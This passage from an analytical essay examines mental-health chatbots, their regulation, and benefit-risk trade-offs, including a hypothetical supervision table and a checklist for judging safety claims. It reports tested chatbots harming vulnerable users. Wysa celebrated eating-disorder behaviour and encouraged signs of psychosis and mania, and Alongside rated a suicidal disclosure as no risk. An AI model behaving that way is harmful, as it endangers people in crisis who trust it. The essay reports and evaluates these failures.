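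Woebot closed on 30 June 2025. The company had raised $123 million and held an FDA breakthrough designation for a postpartum depression product, according to New Atlas' *Therapy shock*. Darcy blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting FDA's requirements for authorisation, Aguilar (2025) reports in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*. This had been a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI, which FDA had given no guidance on testing. Her remaining team of nine began work on a new product that would not involve FDA. Woebot's closure is therefore better evidence about the cost of authorisation than about the merits of scripted chatbots. Competition from LLM products that had not sought approval also contributed, according to Cooper, Guridi and colleagues (2026) in *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being*.

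Wysa also began with scripts. It now uses "Generative AI technology in a deterministic framework", a description quoted in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, which presumably means that fixed rules control when the model may write and what it writes about. Researchers posing as teenagers tested Wysa's consumer app between January and April 2026 for Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*, and rated its risk "Unacceptable". The app celebrated eating-disorder behaviour and responded enthusiastically to signs of psychosis and mania. It also let users leave its suicide-crisis pathway after denying the risk once. A fully scripted product could have that last fault too, so a fixed framework doesn't make a chatbot safe if its rules are poor.

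Slingshot AI announced Ash in a July 2025 press release titled *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy*. In slides for FDA's advisers that November, the company instead called Ash a "consumer wellbeing app" that neither diagnoses nor treats users. The slides also listed cautious design principles, such as not supporting endless conversations and encouraging time with other people. In one example, a user writes at 3 a.m. that they are tired but want to keep talking. Ash suggests rest, while an unnamed AI offers four kinds of conversation to have next.

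A wellness app can be carefully designed, but the wellness label spares its maker from having to prove that to the FDA. The label gives less protection in Britain, where Slingshot AI told users in January 2026 that it was withdrawing Ash because of concerns about breaking the rules (Aguilar, 2026).

OpenAI allows people to use ChatGPT for emotional support. Since October 2025, under OpenAI's published guidelines for model behavior, the Model Spec, ChatGPT should support users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs linked to distress. ChatGPT also refers suicidal users to crisis lines and suggests breaks during long conversations. Cooper, Guridi and colleagues note that critics consider such measures inadequate, partly because the companies have a financial interest in keeping users. Outsiders can compare ChatGPT's replies with the published policy, but no regulator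 has to approve the policy first.

### How well the arguments for caution hold up

Some developers say they put safety first because some harm cannot be undone. Joe Braidwood, who closed his therapy app, Yara AI, in November 2025, wrote that when someone truly vulnerable reaches out, AI becomes "[n]ot just inadequate. Dangerous" (quoted in Behavioral Health Business, *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns*, 2025). The risk of death is a good reason to spend heavily on crisis controls, but a weaker reason to delay a useful product, since someone may also die while waiting for treatment.

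Users' vulnerability is a better argument for supervision than for exclusion. Screening questions at sign-up would miss people in a first psychotic episode, as most of the Vanderbilt patients were, but a clinician reviewing alerts might notice them.

Developers also argue that people need to trust a chatbot before they will confide in it. In its essay, Woebot Health argued more broadly that apps with unsupported claims also damage public confidence in careful products. That is plausible, but many people tell ChatGPT about suicidal plans, evidently without waiting for proof that it is safe. Because these people trust the chatbot, its maker has a duty to them, whether or not it has earned that trust. Common Sense Media adds that failures may be more dangerous in a product that looks clinical, because a teenager who trusts it may not look for other help.

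The commercial argument for putting safety first is that health systems will not buy a product without safety assurance. This is largely true in England, where NHS buyers routinely ask for clinical safety documents. American schools also pay for supervised products, such as Sonar. In Common Sense Media's tests, Sonar's staff phoned the test account's emergency contact within 15 minutes of a simulated crisis. But Sonar reaches about 25,000 young people, while Wysa's consumer app has more than 6 million users. A developer that depends on free downloads gets little commercial reward for assurance. Selling to institutions does not guarantee safety either. Another school product, Alongside, labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None".

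Documenting safety precautions can lower a company's legal exposure, most clearly to negligence claims. It helps less against strict product liability, which does not require carelessness, and Utah's defence protects only companies that follow the policy they filed. Fear of lawsuits can also work against safety by discouraging companies from sharing near misses that others could learn from. Saltz and Leibowicz report that legal sensitivity and competition limit what AI companies share with each other about their work on suicide prevention.

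### The case for moving faster

Critics of strict design first point out that many people have no therapist. More than 70% of people with mental disorders worldwide get no professional treatment, according to *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*. Derrick Hull of Slingshot AI told HIT Consultant (2025) that the aim of Ash was to ensure "that everyone who needs help can access it". Nicholas Jacobson, whose laboratory developed Therabot, urges caution but also supports the argument. In an Associated Press report carried by Newsday, he said that the traditional system "is really failing folks" and that sticking with it was not the answer.

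Strict products may also drive people towards ones with fewer safeguards. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) reports that users have explored LLMs because scripted chatbots are rigid. When Slingshot AI blocked Ash in Illinois, it told users that the law had left "unregulated chatbots" free to cause harm.

Slow approval also does harm, which is hard to see because nobody counts the people who would have recovered. In *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, Moen (2026) counted 1,614 AI-enabled devices on FDA's list in September 2026, none of them generative AI for a mental health condition. Cooper, Guridi and colleagues write that before Woebot, most companies that sought FDA approval for non-AI mental health tools went bankrupt during the process or soon after. The approval system rewards the wrong companies if careful ones go bankrupt while others sell wellness apps.

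These are serious points, but the first assumes that the product works. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada bans, told the Associated Press that offering a bot to people with real mental health problems because of a staff shortage was "such a privileged position". Grow Therapy (2026), which uses AI within clinician-led care, argues that a tool can be accessible without being adequate. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, as Slingshot AI has in the opposite one. "No care" is also the wrong comparison for many users, since most of the English pupils who used AI for support had also found help elsewhere.

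Nobody has measured how many people switch to a riskier chatbot, but if many do, one remedy is to make that chatbot safer. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* argues that general-purpose chatbots should undergo scientific evaluation before public release, as high-risk medical devices do. That would make switching less dangerous, but it could delay products that many people use for harmless purposes. The companies' failures are a good reason to make approval requirements clearer and cheaper, but they do not show that an untested product is safe.

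### A benefit-risk comparison for the example app

The experts Cooper, Guridi and colleagues interviewed agreed that a product's risks should be in proportion to the benefits it guarantees, but disagreed about what proportion is acceptable. Some would accept deadly risks for a few users if a chatbot could cure a severe, otherwise untreatable illness, while others had serious reservations.

The example app offers nothing so dramatic, so its maker needs to compare modest benefits with rare, severe harms. Suppose that 100,000 people want to use it for a year. The following assumptions are illustrative, because no trial has produced reliable figures:

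- 20,000 of these people are at higher risk, for example because of a past suicide attempt or psychosis.
- 5% of users recover who would not have recovered otherwise.
- Without clinicians, the app causes a serious harm, such as a suicide attempt or a psychotic episode, in 1 in 250 higher-risk users and 1 in 4,000 others.
- Having clinicians on call halves both rates.
- A general-purpose chatbot helps people as often as the app does.

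| Design, and where excluded people go | Extra recoveries | Serious harms caused |
|---|---|---|
| Open to all, no clinicians | 5,000 | 100 |
| Higher-risk people excluded, clinicians on call; excluded people use no chatbot | 4,000 | 10 |
| The same, but excluded people use a chatbot as risky as the unsupervised app | 5,000 | 90 |
| The same, but that chatbot is twice as risky | 5,000 | 170 |
| Open to all, clinicians on call | 5,000 | 50 |

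In the second row, exclusion and clinicians together prevent 90 serious harms but lead to 1,000 fewer recoveries, or about 11 lost recoveries for each harm prevented. Many people would accept that. If the true harm rates were ten times lower, about 111 recoveries would be lost for each harm prevented, and the choice would be much less clear.

What happens to the excluded people matters more. If all of them move to a chatbot that is twice as risky, the strict app leads to more harm than the open one, even though its own record looks excellent. The two designs lead to equal harm when about 56% of excluded people move. The maker can influence where these people go by helping them reach human care, and it should follow up to find out where they went.

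If the app is open to everyone, having clinicians on call is better than not having them (50 serious harms against 100), provided they reduce harm. Whether to admit higher-risk people to the supervised app is harder to decide, because admitting them adds 1,000 recoveries but also 40 serious harms compared with the second row. But the table leaves out crises that the app prevents. If supervision prevented more than 40 suicide attempts that would have happened without any app, admitting everyone would lead to more recoveries and fewer serious harms overall.

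Supervision may cost less than a developer expects. At the higher crisis rate used earlier, reviewing alerts took about 460 hours a week. At an assumed $60 an hour, that would cost about $1.4 million a year, or $14 per user. Night cover and calls to users would add to this, but a developer that calls supervision unaffordable should publish its own figures.

### Telling a supported safety claim from a marketing claim

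Parks, Travers and colleagues, in *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?*, call for critical evaluation of mental-health chatbots, although they work for a company, Unmind, that develops digital mental health products. A buyer or clinician can start with the company's own words:

| What to check | Supported claim | Marketing claim |
|---|---|---|
| Result | "Missed 8 of 300 indirect statements about suicide" | "Clinically safe" |
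| Version | Names the version tested and the date | Cites an older version or another company's product |
| Comparison | Reports what happened to similar people without the app | Reports only that users improved |
| Harm | Explains how staff looked for harm and what they found | "No incidents reported" |
| Assessor | Names who did the assessment and who paid | "Externally assessed" |
| Users | Describes the people tested and advertises to the same kind of people | Advertises to everyone and puts the exclusions in the small print |

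Even well-regarded companies fall short on some of these points. Woebot Health said that external assessors checked its compliance with privacy standards every year, but *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) found it unclear who they were.

Another warning sign is when a developer changes how it describes a product without changing the product itself. In September 2025 the app Earkick stopped calling its chatbot an "empathetic AI counselor" and began calling it a "chatbot for self care", the Associated Press reported. The new description may well be more accurate, but it does not make the chatbot safer.

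Slingshot AI told FDA's advisers in its slides that 72% of users of its chatbot, Ash, felt less lonely over ten weeks, but didn't say how many would have felt less lonely without it. The company's study of 20,000 Ash conversations is far more useful to a buyer, because it explains how clinicians looked for missed crises and reports the three mentions of self-harm, none with suicidal intent, that got no crisis information.
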